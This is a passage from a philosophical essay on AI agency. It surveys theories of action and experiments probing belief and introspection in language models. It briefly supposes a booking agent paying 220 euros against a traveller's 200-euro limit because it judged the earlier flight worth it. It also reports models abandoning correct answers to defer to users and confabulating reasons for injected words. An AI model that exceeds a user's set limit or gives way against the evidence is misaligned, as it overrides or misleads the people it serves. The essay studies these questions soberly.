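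*Mind and Reality*, a lecture course, raises the possibility that spiders have intentions after all, and refers students to research on spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. Some jumping spiders take long detours to reach prey, even when they lose sight of it, which suggests that they keep some record of where it is. But this reply has to be true of every creature that guides its own movements. Frankfurt could replace the jumping spider with a simpler animal, and his argument would be unaffected as long as that animal moves its own legs and has no beliefs.

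Wong suggests that the problem arose because philosophers of action had healthy adult humans in mind. They have mostly asked which movements are actions, and have taken it for granted that the individual making them is an agent. With a spider or a machine, we must first ask whether it can act at all. The standard theory can answer that question only if we know what it takes to have a belief or a desire.

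### Belief and desire as roles

Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do. Roughly, a belief is a state that changes with the evidence and guides behaviour in ways that would satisfy the system's desires if the belief were true. A desire is a state that guides behaviour towards making the world match it. Someone who wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge, but finds none, gives up the belief, keeps the desire and goes to the shop. These roles do not depend on any particular material, so silicon could fill them as neurons do.

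List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines beliefs as representing what things are like, and desires as representing a target state or ranking possible states. He and Philip Pettit used similar ideas in *Group Agency* (2011), a book about whether organisations can be agents. Their three conditions for being an agent are that a system has states that represent how things are, has states that motivate it by specifying how things are to be, and can act on both when the world does not match the specification.

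A thermostat meets these conditions if they are applied loosely. Its sensor represents the temperature, its dial specifies the target temperature, and its switch acts when the two differ. A robot vacuum cleaner may not meet the second condition. It has a map, but its program may contain no representation of a clean floor, only a rule that starts the motor when there is dust. One could count the rule itself as a motivational state, but if any rule counts, the second condition no longer excludes anything.

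Dung adopts a stricter account of the roles, from the philosophers Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak, that excludes both machines. On their account, beliefs must be sufficiently separate from motivational states and must combine with one another and with different goals. Beliefs must also have some internal structure, typically with parts that stand for objects or properties, and the system must be able to revise them in light of new evidence. A person who believes that it is cold can put on a coat, close the window or warn a friend, depending on what else she wants and believes. The thermostat's temperature reading serves one goal and leads to one response. Dung thinks that some present or near-future reinforcement-learning systems might meet the stricter standard if they learn how their surroundings work and use what they learn to choose actions.

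### Building the theory into software

The belief-desire-intention architecture is the most direct attempt to put this psychology into a machine. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) explains that such a program represents the three states explicitly and uses its beliefs to select intentions aimed at satisfying its desires. Intentions are separate because wanting something does not settle what to do. In 1963 Davidson hoped to explain intention without treating it as a separate state, but he later changed his mind, noting that a person can intend to build a squirrel house without ever taking a step towards it. The architecture draws on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who stressed that an intention settles a question, so the agent need not reconsider it at every moment.

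To book the flight to Lisbon, a program of this kind could use a table of fares, seats and departure times as its "beliefs", and a direct flight on Friday and a low price as its "desires". It updates the table from the airlines' sites, works out which goals it can now pursue, and commits to one, such as buying a seat on the morning flight. It then takes a plan for buying seats from a stored library and carries out the next step. It keeps this intention until it has bought the seat or can no longer buy it. If the flight sells out, the program updates the table, drops the intention and chooses again.

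Whether the table's entries fill the role of beliefs depends on what the program does with them, not on the table being called "beliefs". A programmer could rename it "table 7" throughout, and the software would book the same flight. The entry "the morning flight is full" can lead the program to choose another flight, search a different airport or warn the traveller, which is more than the thermostat can do with its reading. The program can still use the entry only in the ways the programmer's rules allow. A human traveller might also infer that there will be a queue at the gate, and leave home earlier.

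Some critics would say that even a much richer table has no meaning of its own. Wong mentions John Searle's view that AI has only "derivative" intentionality, meaning that its states are about things only because people interpret them that way. A functionalist can reply that the entry for the morning flight changes when someone buys the last seat, whether or not anyone is reading the table. I find this reply persuasive for simple facts about seats and fares.

 

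The architecture makes the climber's problem easier to solve. The designer of such a program can say that a belief and desire cause an action in the right way only if they do so through the routine that weighs goals and selects plans. Suppose the program wants to save money and has an entry stating that a lapsed reservation costs nothing. Storing this entry overloads the memory, the program crashes, and the reservation lapses. The program's belief and desire gave it a reason to let the reservation lapse, but they caused the lapse only through a fault, much as the climber's did through his nerves. In a trained neural network, nobody has written a routine for weighing goals, so it is harder to tell a choice from a fault.

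### Real patterns or inner causes

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way to ascribe beliefs to a machine without examining its internal workings. We work out what a rational system in the machine's situation ought to believe and want, then predict that the machine will do whatever serves those desires. List quotes Dennett's view that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. On that definition, no fact about such a system's internal workings could show that it lacks beliefs.

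This seems to make beliefs depend on the observer. Dennett answered in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. A string of a thousand digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has such a pattern, even if someone copying it out digit by digit doesn't notice. Similarly, a person who traced every electrical event in a chess computer could predict its next move, but might miss that many different sequences of events would have led to the same capture of the queen.

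Opponents of this view think beliefs must be internal representations that cause behaviour. Imagine two chess programs that always make the same moves. One represents the board and works out the consequences of each move, while the other looks up every position in an impossibly large table. The intentional stance predicts both equally well, so on Dennett's definition both have beliefs about the game. If a belief must be an internal state that combines with others to produce the move, only the first program has beliefs. Wong compares the two approaches to a field biologist who watches an unfamiliar species and a physiologist who studies the mechanisms inside it. Davidson's theory fits the physiologist's approach, since we could describe the climber's behaviour usefully without knowing what loosened his grip.

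List takes a middle position, treating success with the intentional stance as evidence of agency but not as its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. He also answers the objection that a machine's low-level algorithm leaves its beliefs no causal role. When someone raises her arm to vote, her intention makes the difference because she would not have raised her arm without it, and with it she would also have done so in other similar circumstances. The exact state of her neurons is too detailed to explain this, because many other states would have led to the same vote. List argues that if a machine's actions vary with its representations and goals in the same way, those states control what it does, even though an algorithm implements them.

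The two views can disagree about whether a chess program has a particular belief. Dennett reported a designer's remark that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped to predict the program's play, although the program contained no explicit rule to that effect. For Dennett, this tendency is enough to say that the program has the belief. Someone who requires an internal representation can agree that the program represents where the queen is, but not that it believes anything about when to move it.

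Even the behavioural evidence is mixed for language models. Ward notes that incidental features of a prompt can change what a model does, and List mentions the objection that a model may give inconsistent answers to different users. Both would make it harder to ascribe stable beliefs from behaviour. The stance also gives different results depending on what one is trying to predict. Dung says that one best predicts a sufficiently complex model with only basic training by assuming that it aims to predict text accurately, but a user of a model trained further as an assistant will do better by assuming that it aims to answer the question. A model's fluent talk of beliefs is weak evidence that it has any, because it learned from text written by people who had beliefs.

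Because this account requires representations, whether a model has beliefs depends on its internal states. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whom List cites, argue that training a model to predict text could give it beliefs as a by-product, since an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. They consider whether this has happened largely an empirical question. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) found internal units that reliably encode places and dates, and List presents this as evidence that models may have a basic picture of the world. On the standard theory, however, such states are beliefs only if they also help cause what the model does.

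### Experiments on language models

In February 2026, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues tested for such causes in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, both older than the leading systems of 2026, questions such as "What is the capital of France?" and added a false claim, for example that it is New York. Each model reasoned in writing before giving a final answer, which the researchers treated as its action.

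They defined a belief as a representation that emerges inside the model in response to the prompt. To detect it, they copied the model's internal state at one point in its reasoning into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the resulting text mentioned Paris, they counted that state as carrying Paris. The "belief dominance" of an answer is

BD = n / N,

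where N is the number of internal states examined and n is the number that carried the answer. Subtracting the false answer's score from the true answer's gives a difference between −1 and 1, which is positive when the true answer dominates.

The table gives the median difference for factual questions, all of which the models could answer correctly when there was no false claim.

| What the prompt contained | Gemma | Llama |
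|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false answer, from an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false answer, with an instruction to defer to the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

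Stating the false answer as fact had a much larger effect than merely mentioning it, so the measure does not just count words in the prompt. The credibility of the source also mattered, though less. The same pattern appeared, but more weakly, in a second task, where the model had to work out who or what a pronoun referred to.

To test for causation, they intervened while the model was reasoning. They repeatedly added to its computation an internal state that carried the answer the model had not chosen, stopping before the final answer. An intervention succeeded if it shifted the relative scores of the two answers in the intended direction, which would happen half the time by chance. For factual questions, strengthening the false answer succeeded in 85.4% of cases in Gemma and 75.5% in Llama, and strengthening the true answer succeeded in 66.7% in Gemma and 83.3% in Llama. The rates for pronouns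 were between 67.3% and 82.6%. A small shift counts as a success even if the same answer still scores higher, so these figures do not measure how often the model changed its answer.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether the models could monitor these states. They showed a model 30 examples labelled low, medium or high according to how dominant one answer was, without explaining the labels, and asked it to label new cases. Chance accuracy was 33%. On factual questions Gemma reached 42 to 48% and Llama 46 to 54%, but on pronouns Llama was barely above chance. When the researchers inserted a state carrying the false answer into Gemma during the factual task, it rated that answer's dominance as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%. They call this evidence preliminary.

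They conclude that the models have belief-guided agency. Their test comes from a list of proposed indicators of consciousness, but they do not claim that the models are conscious. They also do not claim to know which parts of a model select one answer over another. Because they treated language models as agents from the start, their results cannot settle Wong's question of whether such a system can act at all.

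The results show that internal states which vary with the evidence help to cause the answer. It is less clear whether these states are beliefs. The method detects a representation of Paris, whereas a belief would be that Paris is the capital of France. A model with this belief should also use it elsewhere, such as when asked which city the French president lives in. Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this by inserting new facts into models and measuring how robust the facts were and how well they generalised.

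A further difficulty is that telling Gemma to defer to the user, instead of telling it to trust its own knowledge, moved the score from −0.01 to −0.49. If the instruction changed only the model's aim, a measure of belief should not have changed. An employee whose boss insists that the capital of France is New York, for example, may agree aloud without changing her mind. One could reply that an instruction to treat the user as authoritative also gives the model information about how reliable the user is. But then the experiment does not separate belief from motivation, and the stricter account of belief requires that separation.

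The standard theory also requires a desire, which this experiment did not test for. Ward thinks that reinforcement learning arguably makes language models more coherently goal-directed, but he warns that a system trained by reward may not adopt the reward as its goal. A high score in training is therefore poor evidence about a model's goals. Better evidence would be an internal state that researchers could alter to change which outcome the model pursues without changing its beliefs about how to reach each outcome. Psychologists do something similar with rats when they make a food less attractive and check whether the animal still presses the lever for it.

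## Agents as things that reflect on themselves

The standard theory explains an action as a movement caused by an intention, which is caused by a desire and a belief. In a 1992 paper, "What Happens When Someone Acts?", the philosopher David Velleman objected that this leaves out the person. All of these events take place in someone, as digestion does, and the theory includes nothing that she herself does.

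Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. He takes offence at chance remarks, raises his voice, and the two part in anger. Only later does he realise that old grievances had already led him to decide to end the friendship, and that this decision had sharpened his words. His desire caused the decision and the decision caused the words, yet he may feel that the words came from his resentment rather than from him. Unlike the climber whose nerves loosened his grip, this man had made a decision.

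Velleman accepted that the quarrel was purposeful behaviour but thought it fell short of full human action. He and several other philosophers concluded that a full agent must also have some relation to her own motives. Their theories are still point notions, because this relation holds within one individual.

### Endorsing, understanding and judging one's motives

Harry Frankfurt had proposed such a relation in 1971, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". He compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. The unwilling addict wants not to act on his craving, and when he gives in, he feels that something other than his own will has made him do it. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt held that the willing addict makes the craving his own by endorsing it. He used the term "wanton" for a being that does not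 care which of its desires it acts on, and he counted very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons.

Gary Watson replied in 1975 that the desire to be free of a craving is only one more desire. If a craving can move an addict without being truly his, so can his wish to be rid of it, and a further wish about that wish would raise the same doubt. Another difficulty is that someone may endorse a desire only because an oppressive upbringing taught her to. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that many philosophers doubt she is then directing her own life.

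Velleman looked for a motive that nobody can step back from. A person can step back from a craving and ask whether she has reason to act on it. But in asking, she is already acting on her wish to act for reasons, so she cannot step back from that wish in the same way. Velleman later described it as a wish to make sense to oneself. In his illustration, retold by Swanepoel and Corks, Frankenstein would have to give his monster a desire to know what it is doing, so that it did only what it had made up its mind to do, before it could be an agent. The man who quarrelled with his friend fell short because he did not know what he was doing until afterwards. A common worry about this account is that the wish to make sense to oneself can favour the wrong action. A pessimist who expects to fail an exam would make sense to himself by failing it, but that is not a good reason to fail.

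Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), started from the same ability to step back, but she focused on whether a desire gives someone a reason to act at all, rather than on which desire he wants to win, as Frankfurt's addict does. A soldier who feels an urge to run, for example, can ask whether the danger is a reason to run. To answer, he needs a principle about what counts as a reason. Korsgaard traced such principles to his practical identity, a description under which he values himself, such as soldier or father. On her view, he acts as a whole person when he does what such a principle supports.

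Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, describes the same ability in the case of belief. If someone asks a woman whether she believes the food truck is closed, she normally looks at the truck, not into her own mind. Once she decides, she is answerable for the claim and ought to withdraw it if the window reopens. A cat that has learned to link the sound of a tin opener with food expects food when it hears that sound, but Rousse thinks the cat cannot ask whether it is good evidence. He also says the cat cannot revise its expectation in light of counter-evidence. This overstates the contrast, since a cat will usually stop coming if food stops following the sound. But the cat presumably cannot treat the evidence *as* evidence or defend its conclusion to anyone.

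Rousse denies that current language models have this ability. He says a system with it would have to store its claims as lasting commitments, detect conflicts between them and new evidence, care about getting things right, and change its mind because it was wrong. He points out that models often accept a user's correction at once, even when their first answer was right and the user gave no reason to change it. This shows at most that their commitments are weak, since a junior employee who gives way to an insistent manager still has beliefs. Rousse himself notes that some training methods reward models for deferring to the user. A model trained to hold its ground would pass this test.

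Rousse's deeper objection would still apply after such training. In his view, a model that writes "I was mistaken" has only changed state in response to new input, whereas a person withdraws a claim because they see that the world is not as they claimed. But a person's change of mind also has causes, and he does not say what a system would need for a caused change to count as a revision made for a reason. His requirement of lasting commitments is easier to check. A model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, but a language-model agent with a memory can record on Monday that the Friday flight is full and correct the record on Tuesday.

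### Bandura's four features

Albert Bandura reached a similar picture from psychology, where he studied how people take on difficult tasks and persist with them. In "Social Cognitive Theory: An Agentic Perspective" (2001), he listed four core features of human agency:

- Intentionality: the person forms a plan of action and commits herself to carrying it out. Merely predicting that she will be in Lisbon on Friday is not enough.
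- Forethought: she sets goals, anticipates the likely consequences of what she might do, and lets them guide what she does now.
- Self-reactiveness: she monitors her own conduct, compares it with her standards, and corrects or encourages herself accordingly.
- Self-reflectiveness: she examines her own thoughts, motives and abilities, and judges whether they are adequate.

Bandura emphasized people's beliefs about their own abilities, because someone who expects to fail has little incentive to start or to continue when things get hard. His features of agency describe a psychological process over time, whereas Frankfurt and Korsgaard asked what makes a desire or an action someone's own.

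The software that books the flight to Lisbon seems to have the first three to some degree. It plans steps and follows them, rejects a fare because the connection is too short, and tries again when the payment fails. However, the standards in Bandura's text are personal, and the software's standards came from the traveller. Self-reflectiveness would require it to judge how good it is at, say, interpreting fare conditions, and to ask for help where it is weak. Some programs have the model review its own work before they continue, but a review can find a wrong date without assessing any ability. A rat that presses a lever because it expects food has some forethought but, as far as anyone knows, does not judge its own ability to press levers.

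### Swanepoel's four criteria

In 2021, Danielle Swanepoel proposed "Common Ground Agency", a list of minimal criteria for any agent, human or artificial: deliberative self-reflection, awareness of self in time, critical awareness of environment, and norm violation. She meant the list to avoid the complaint that definitions of agency favour humans.

On a natural reading, an agent with deliberative self-reflection weighs its own motives before it acts, as Korsgaard's soldier does. An agent that is aware of itself in time regards a past and a future as its own, so it can make a promise or regret one. An agent with critical awareness of its environment questions what it senses, as a traveller does when she sees a fare of four euros and suspects a mistake. To violate a norm, an agent must be able to break a rule it recognises. A father who parks illegally outside a hospital to carry in his injured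 child knows the rule and decides to break it. A thermostat that overheats a room because of a faulty sensor violates no norm, since it doesn't recognise any rule.

Swanepoel concluded that AI fails to meet at least two of the four criteria. According to Swanepoel and Corks, one of these is norm violation, which requires normativity, and Swanepoel found none in AI. They also consider Deborah Johnson's suggestion that a machine has whatever intentionality its designers put into it. They answer that borrowed intentions do not fit well with autonomy or with recognising norms, which most philosophers regard as basic to agency.

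Swanepoel reached her verdict before the public had chatbots built on large language models, and norm violation is now harder to judge. Suppose the traveller sets a limit of 200 euros and the booking software pays 220, writing that the limit was 200 but the earlier arrival seemed worth the extra 20. The charge would be the same if the software had misread the limit as 250. To tell a violation from an error, one would have to find out whether the software represented the limit correctly when it paid and whether some other consideration outweighed it. Even then, Swanepoel could ask whether the limit was a norm for the software or just another number in a calculation.

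### The trapeze artist and the philosopher

Swanepoel and Corks later added the ability to break ties. They took this idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone choosing between a daring career as a trapeze artist and a quieter one as a philosopher. Even after the person has considered every reason for each career, neither has the stronger case.

Chang sees three ways to proceed. The person could toss a coin, which is fine for choosing between chicken and fish on a flight but seems wrong for choosing a career. She could go through her reasons again and hope that something settles the choice. Or she could take some consideration, such as her secret love of sequins, and make it her reason by an act of will. Chang calls this a voluntarist reason, as opposed to given reasons, which a person finds in the world or in her desires. By committing herself to it, she also helps to determine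 who she is.

From this Swanepoel and Corks build an argument that one can set out in five steps:

1. An agent's given reasons sometimes fail to settle an important choice.
2. In such a case, an agent can create a new reason by willing a consideration to count.
3. This ability is a hallmark of agency.
4. Current AI systems break ties only by logic, mathematics, arbitrary ordering or chance, none of which creates a reason.
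5. So current AI systems lack a hallmark of agency.

Some philosophers doubt that real ties occur. Swanepoel and Corks cite Champagne (2015), who concluded that either two options never have exactly equal value for anyone, or people must resolve ties by something other than reasoning, such as the will. Chang has a good answer to the first possibility. If the two careers had exactly equal value, adding a euro a month to the philosopher's salary should settle the choice, but it plainly would not. She calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. Parity also separates her case from most ties in machines. A program that gives each option a single score cannot represent parity, because two scores are either equal or unequal, and the smallest increase in one breaks a tie.

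It is less clear that people create reasons. If the woman already loved sequins, that love was a given reason, and she should have counted it when she weighed the careers. If she did, willing it to count again looks like counting it twice. Chang's defender can say that commitment gives the love a weight it lacked before, much as making a promise creates a new reason. But a promise gives another person a claim, while the woman can release herself from her commitment whenever she likes. Swanepoel and Corks also point out that ties rarely stop people from choosing, but a mental coin toss would explain this as well as creating reasons would.

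An outside observer would find it hard to tell whether someone chose for a reason or invented the reason afterwards. In Swanepoel and Corks's example, a personnel manager faces two equally good candidates and takes one candidate's membership of a debating club as her reason for choosing him. She might instead have picked him for no reason and thought of the club later. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 how easily people invent such reasons. They asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked for an explanation. Most participants did not notice the swap, and some justified their "choice" by features that only the rejected face had. An observer could check whether the manager's reason lasts, for instance by seeing whether she gives debating more weight in the next round of hiring, but someone who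 has invented a reason may also stick to it to appear consistent.

Even if the ability exists, calling it a hallmark of agency does not make it necessary for it. The woman was an agent when she bought her breakfast, although she had no tie to break. Swanepoel and Corks say only that machines may lack one of several features, which is compatible with machines being agents.

Swanepoel and Corks draw their evidence about machines from classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories, and particularly from groups of classifiers that vote. Suppose ten networks classify a photograph, and five vote for "dog" and five for "cat". To break the tie, the program can pick the animal that was more common in the training data, assuming that new photographs resemble the old ones. It can also average the networks' confidence or look up the most similar known photograph. If the tie remains, it can follow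 the network with the lowest index number or choose at random. Swanepoel and Corks treat the vote as a fair analogue of a person considering a decision from several sides.

Classifying a photograph is a poor parallel to choosing a career, however, because the photograph either shows a dog or does not. A person who can't tell should look for better evidence or admit that she doesn't know, and she would be mistaken to *will* a reason to believe that it shows a dog. Chang's account is about what to do, whereas a classifier that breaks a tie by confidence does what a sensible person would do about a question of fact. Swanepoel and Corks say that similar methods may apply in automated hiring, where the question is partly practical, but they still describe the methods in terms of classification.

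The claim that machines break ties *only* in these ways also fits language models badly. Asked to choose between two equally good candidates, a model may write that the debating club suggests an ability to handle clients, and then recommend the debater. The sentence about the club becomes part of the text from which the model computes its recommendation, so it can influence the outcome as a reason would. But the model might also have invented the reason to fit a choice it was already going to make. One can test for this by running the request many times with the candidates in both orders. The model is rationalising if it always prefers whoever comes first and finds a new reason to match. If it instead settles on debating in one run and applies that standard to later candidates in the same run, it is doing much of what the manager does.

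Swanepoel and Corks could reply that the model only calculates, with some chance involved when the software samples a token. But the manager's brain may also work by physical law and some chance, so this cannot be the whole difference. At the end of their paper, they rely on a stronger claim from Dieter Schönecker, that a being without an "I" does not want or think anything. If that is right, machines cannot create reasons, but the argument then depends on this claim, and the discussion of ties adds little.

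### Infants, chimpanzees and the reply from richer agency

All these accounts set demanding requirements for agency. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, object to "threshold" accounts, which set a single standard that a thing either meets or does not. They ask whether dolphins, bonobos and human infants would meet standards based on the psychology of healthy adults. A small child or a chimpanzee may grab a toy because it wants to play with it, without being able to assess whether taking it is reasonable. People with some cognitive disabilities also form intentions and act on them without meeting a demanding standard of rationality.

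Symons and Abumusab did not have Swanepoel's list in mind, and they recommend her paper as an overview. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, criticise her conception of agency because it requires mental states such as beliefs and desires and would exclude most animals as well as machines. They still want a threshold, because people treat agents differently from other things. For example, the owner of a cat that likes to push mugs off tables learns to anticipate this and puts the mugs away. Their lower threshold is that a system's actions must depend on what it has experienced and learned as an individual. A cat meets this threshold, but they judge that current language models do not yet.

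A defender of reflective theories can reply that these theories describe a richer kind of agency and leave room for a simpler one. Frankfurt himself held this view. He thought a spider moves its own legs, and that his "wantons" act even though they take no stand on their desires. Korsgaard later argued that animals act too, because instinct gives them the principles that humans have to choose. Formosa and colleagues grant a bacterium "basic" agency and reserve critical self-reflection for "autonomous" agency. Rousse says that people act skillfully without reflecting much of the time, and that it is enough if they *can* step back when something goes wrong or someone challenges them.

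The reply protects these philosophers from the charge that they exclude infants. But a theory of the richer kind of agency can show only that a machine is not the sort of agent an adult human is. It cannot rule out that the machine is an agent of some other sort. Swanepoel presents her criteria as minimal, so she cannot use the reply unless she stops calling them that. She could instead argue that what infants and chimpanzees do is not agency, but that seems much harder to believe than any of her criteria. Wong traces the older way of thinking to the argument that action requires reason and reason requires language, so only creatures with language act. He notes that this view has recently come under serious attack.

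Formosa and colleagues also deny that current AI has autonomous agency, for a reason that doesn't depend on infants and animals. They compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, because developers impose a system's values through training and the system cannot criticise and revise them. Nobody chooses their first values, so the source of the values cannot be decisive, and the argument depends on the claim that the systems cannot revise them. This is an empirical claim, which Formosa and colleagues assert without testing. A language model can write a criticism of the values it was trained on, but that doesn't settle whether the criticism changes what it does next.

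### The feeling of having done something

Besides being aware of their reasons, people usually have a simpler awareness that they are acting. Someone who turns on a lamp feels that she did it, and she would not feel this if the lamp came on by itself. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency. Swanepoel and Corks suggest that it may contribute to the self-conception that Velleman's theory requires.

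The most common explanation of why a movement feels like one's own is that the brain compares what it predicted with what happened. When it sends a command *u* to a body in state *x*, it also predicts what the senses will report, ŝ = f(x, u). If the difference between this prediction and the actual report, |s − ŝ|, is small, the movement feels like one's own. If it is large, something else seems to have caused the movement. This would explain why it is hard to tickle oneself, since the brain predicts the touch and dampens the sensation. Chris Frith and others have used the same idea to explain why some patients with schizophrenia feel that an outside force is moving their limbs. They propose that the movements suit the patients' goals but feel foreign because of a fault in prediction.

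Asking people whether they feel responsible is a crude way to measure this, so researchers have looked for an indirect sign. In 2002, Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras published an experiment in which participants watched a fast-moving clock hand and pressed a key whenever they liked. A tone followed a quarter of a second later. Participants reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. In other trials, a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, and the tone followed the twitch. The researchers compared each report with trials in which the movement or the tone occurred alone.

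| What moved the finger | Shift in the perceived time of the movement | Shift in the perceived time of the tone |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own decision | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier |
| A magnetic pulse | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later |

After a voluntary press, the movement and the tone seemed 61 milliseconds closer together than expected from separate judgements of each, and after a forced twitch they seemed 58 milliseconds further apart. The researchers called the shortening of the perceived interval "intentional binding", and many later studies used it to measure the sense of agency.

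Researchers dispute whether intentional binding measures the sense of agency. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to show participants a hand pressing a button. Sometimes the hand copied the participant's own movement, and sometimes it moved while the participant did nothing. When the researchers matched the timing and appearance of the events, the binding was equally strong in both conditions. They concluded that people perceive two events as closer together in time when they believe one caused the other, whether or not they intended either. Binding would then be evidence of perceived causation and only weak evidence of agency. *Point and Network Notions of Artificial Intelligence Agency* uses intentional binding to explain why people see machines as agents, so the dispute affects its argument too. If the effect needs only a cause and a prompt result, people should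 also show it when they watch one domino knock over another.

Roberto Legaspi, Zhengqi He and Taro Toyoizumi discussed giving machines a sense of agency in a 2019 paper, "Synthetic agency". Swanepoel and Corks report that Legaspi and colleagues found few working examples. Most were robots that predict how their own movements will change their sensor readings and so learn to tell themselves apart from their surroundings. Legaspi and colleagues added that a full sense of agency would also draw on background beliefs and on cues from the situation, as when a woman finds the lamp on and remembers that her husband is home. Even a robot vacuum cleaner could have the simple version. It could predict from the turning of its wheels how far it will travel, and if its other sensors show that it has moved sideways, it can conclude that someone has pushed it.

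The comparison of prediction and outcome is distinct from the feeling of agency, so we should not assume that this signal is the missing ingredient in agency. In an experiment that Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod published in 1998, participants drew a straight line towards a target while a screen hid their hand and a computer bent the visible trace to one side. They steered the other way to compensate, but reported that their hand had moved straight ahead. The comparison had guided the movement without their being aware of it.

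The feeling can also arise without the action. In an experiment that Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley reported in 1999, participants shared control of a computer mouse with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. When the partner forced the pointer to stop on a picture, such as one of a swan, participants were more likely to say they had intended the stop if they had heard the word "swan" a moment before. So the comparison is part of how an agent controls its movements, while the feeling of agency looks more like a report that is usually right but sometimes wrong. A patient who reaches for a glass and believes that an alien force moved his arm still reached for the glass, at least on the accounts that define action by guidance or by belief and desire. A chess program has even less need of the signal, since no outside force interferes with its moves.

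### Whether language models can observe their own states

Self-reflection requires some access to oneself, and researchers have begun to measure how much access language models have. A model's fluent talk about itself is weak evidence of this access, so an experimenter must know what is in the model by some other means and check whether the model's report matches.

In "Tell me about yourself" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer risky options in a series of choices, without any text that described the models as risk-takers. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as bold. Velleman's agent also has a conception of its own traits, but it uses this conception to decide what to do. In Betley's experiment, the training shaped both the choices and the self-descriptions, but nothing showed that the self-descriptions influenced the choices.

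In "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tested whether language models have access to their own momentary states. He found the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's computation during an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective strength and position. It almost never claimed to notice a thought when he had injected nothing, so the successes were not lucky guesses. It also answered before the concept had appeared in its text, so it could not have inferred the concept by reading its own output.

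Later results make this ability look narrow. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found the same 20% in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but performance collapsed when the question took a slightly different form, such as multiple choice. The small model was better at judging how strong an injection was on a four-point scale, answering correctly up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The models that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested did only modestly better than guessing when they rated their own internal states. All these models are older than the leading systems of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

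Reflecting on a state, as Frankfurt and Korsgaard describe it, also requires much more than noticing it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict knows that he craves the drug, but knowing this does not make him willing or give him control. None of these experiments gave a model a motive and then tested whether it could reject the motive and act otherwise.

One test in Lindsey's study comes closer to the sense of agency. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident. He then repeated the test but injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before the word appeared. This time the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up an explanation for it. Apparently it had compared the word with a record of what it had been about to write,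 much as the brain is supposed to compare a movement with a prediction. It also claimed a word that the experimenter had put there, which is the same kind of mistake made by the participants who heard "swan" just before the pointer stopped.

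## Agents as things that keep themselves going

Theories of self-reflection take the adult human as their model, while many biologists and philosophers of biology start from the single cell. A bacterium cannot examine its motives, but it falls apart if it stops feeding and repairing itself, so some of what it does affects whether it goes on existing. In *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, Ball (2023) cites as typical a definition in which a living thing has agency because it helps to keep itself in existence and working by adjusting its structure and behaviour to its circumstances.

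Barandiaran and colleagues gave this idea its most exact form in 2009, when they proposed that an agent must meet three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They argue for each condition by describing cases that meet the other two but should not count as agents.

### Drawing one's own boundary

An observer can divide a room into "system" and "surroundings" however she likes. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues follow, distinguished the identity that people give an artefact from the identity that an organism has of its own. The parts of a clock are mechanically connected, but which of them belong to it *as a clock* depends on someone's interest in telling the time.

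The regress of observers, each needing another to draw its boundary, shows only that some agents must draw their own. There is a further reason to require this of all agents. On this account, an agent's norms derive from its individuality. What is good or bad for a system depends on which processes make it up, so an observer who chose the processes would also be choosing the norms.

### Being the source of what one does

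Any system exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, and interactional asymmetry is meant to separate acting from mere exchange. One proposal is that an agent supplies the energy for what it does. This distinguishes a bacterium that swims from one that drifts, but it wrongly implies that a gliding bird, which the wind carries, is not acting.

Another proposal uses statistics to judge whether a system is the source of changes in its surroundings. It counts as the source if changes inside it regularly come before those changes and help to predict them. Barandiaran and colleagues object that someone who dives off a cliff is acting, unlike someone who falls, but the two differ physically for only a split second before gravity and air resistance dominate both descents. Researchers would probably miss the difference unless they had a large sample of almost identical dives and falls.

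The authors replace both proposals with modulation. Let S be the state of the agent and E the state of its environment:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

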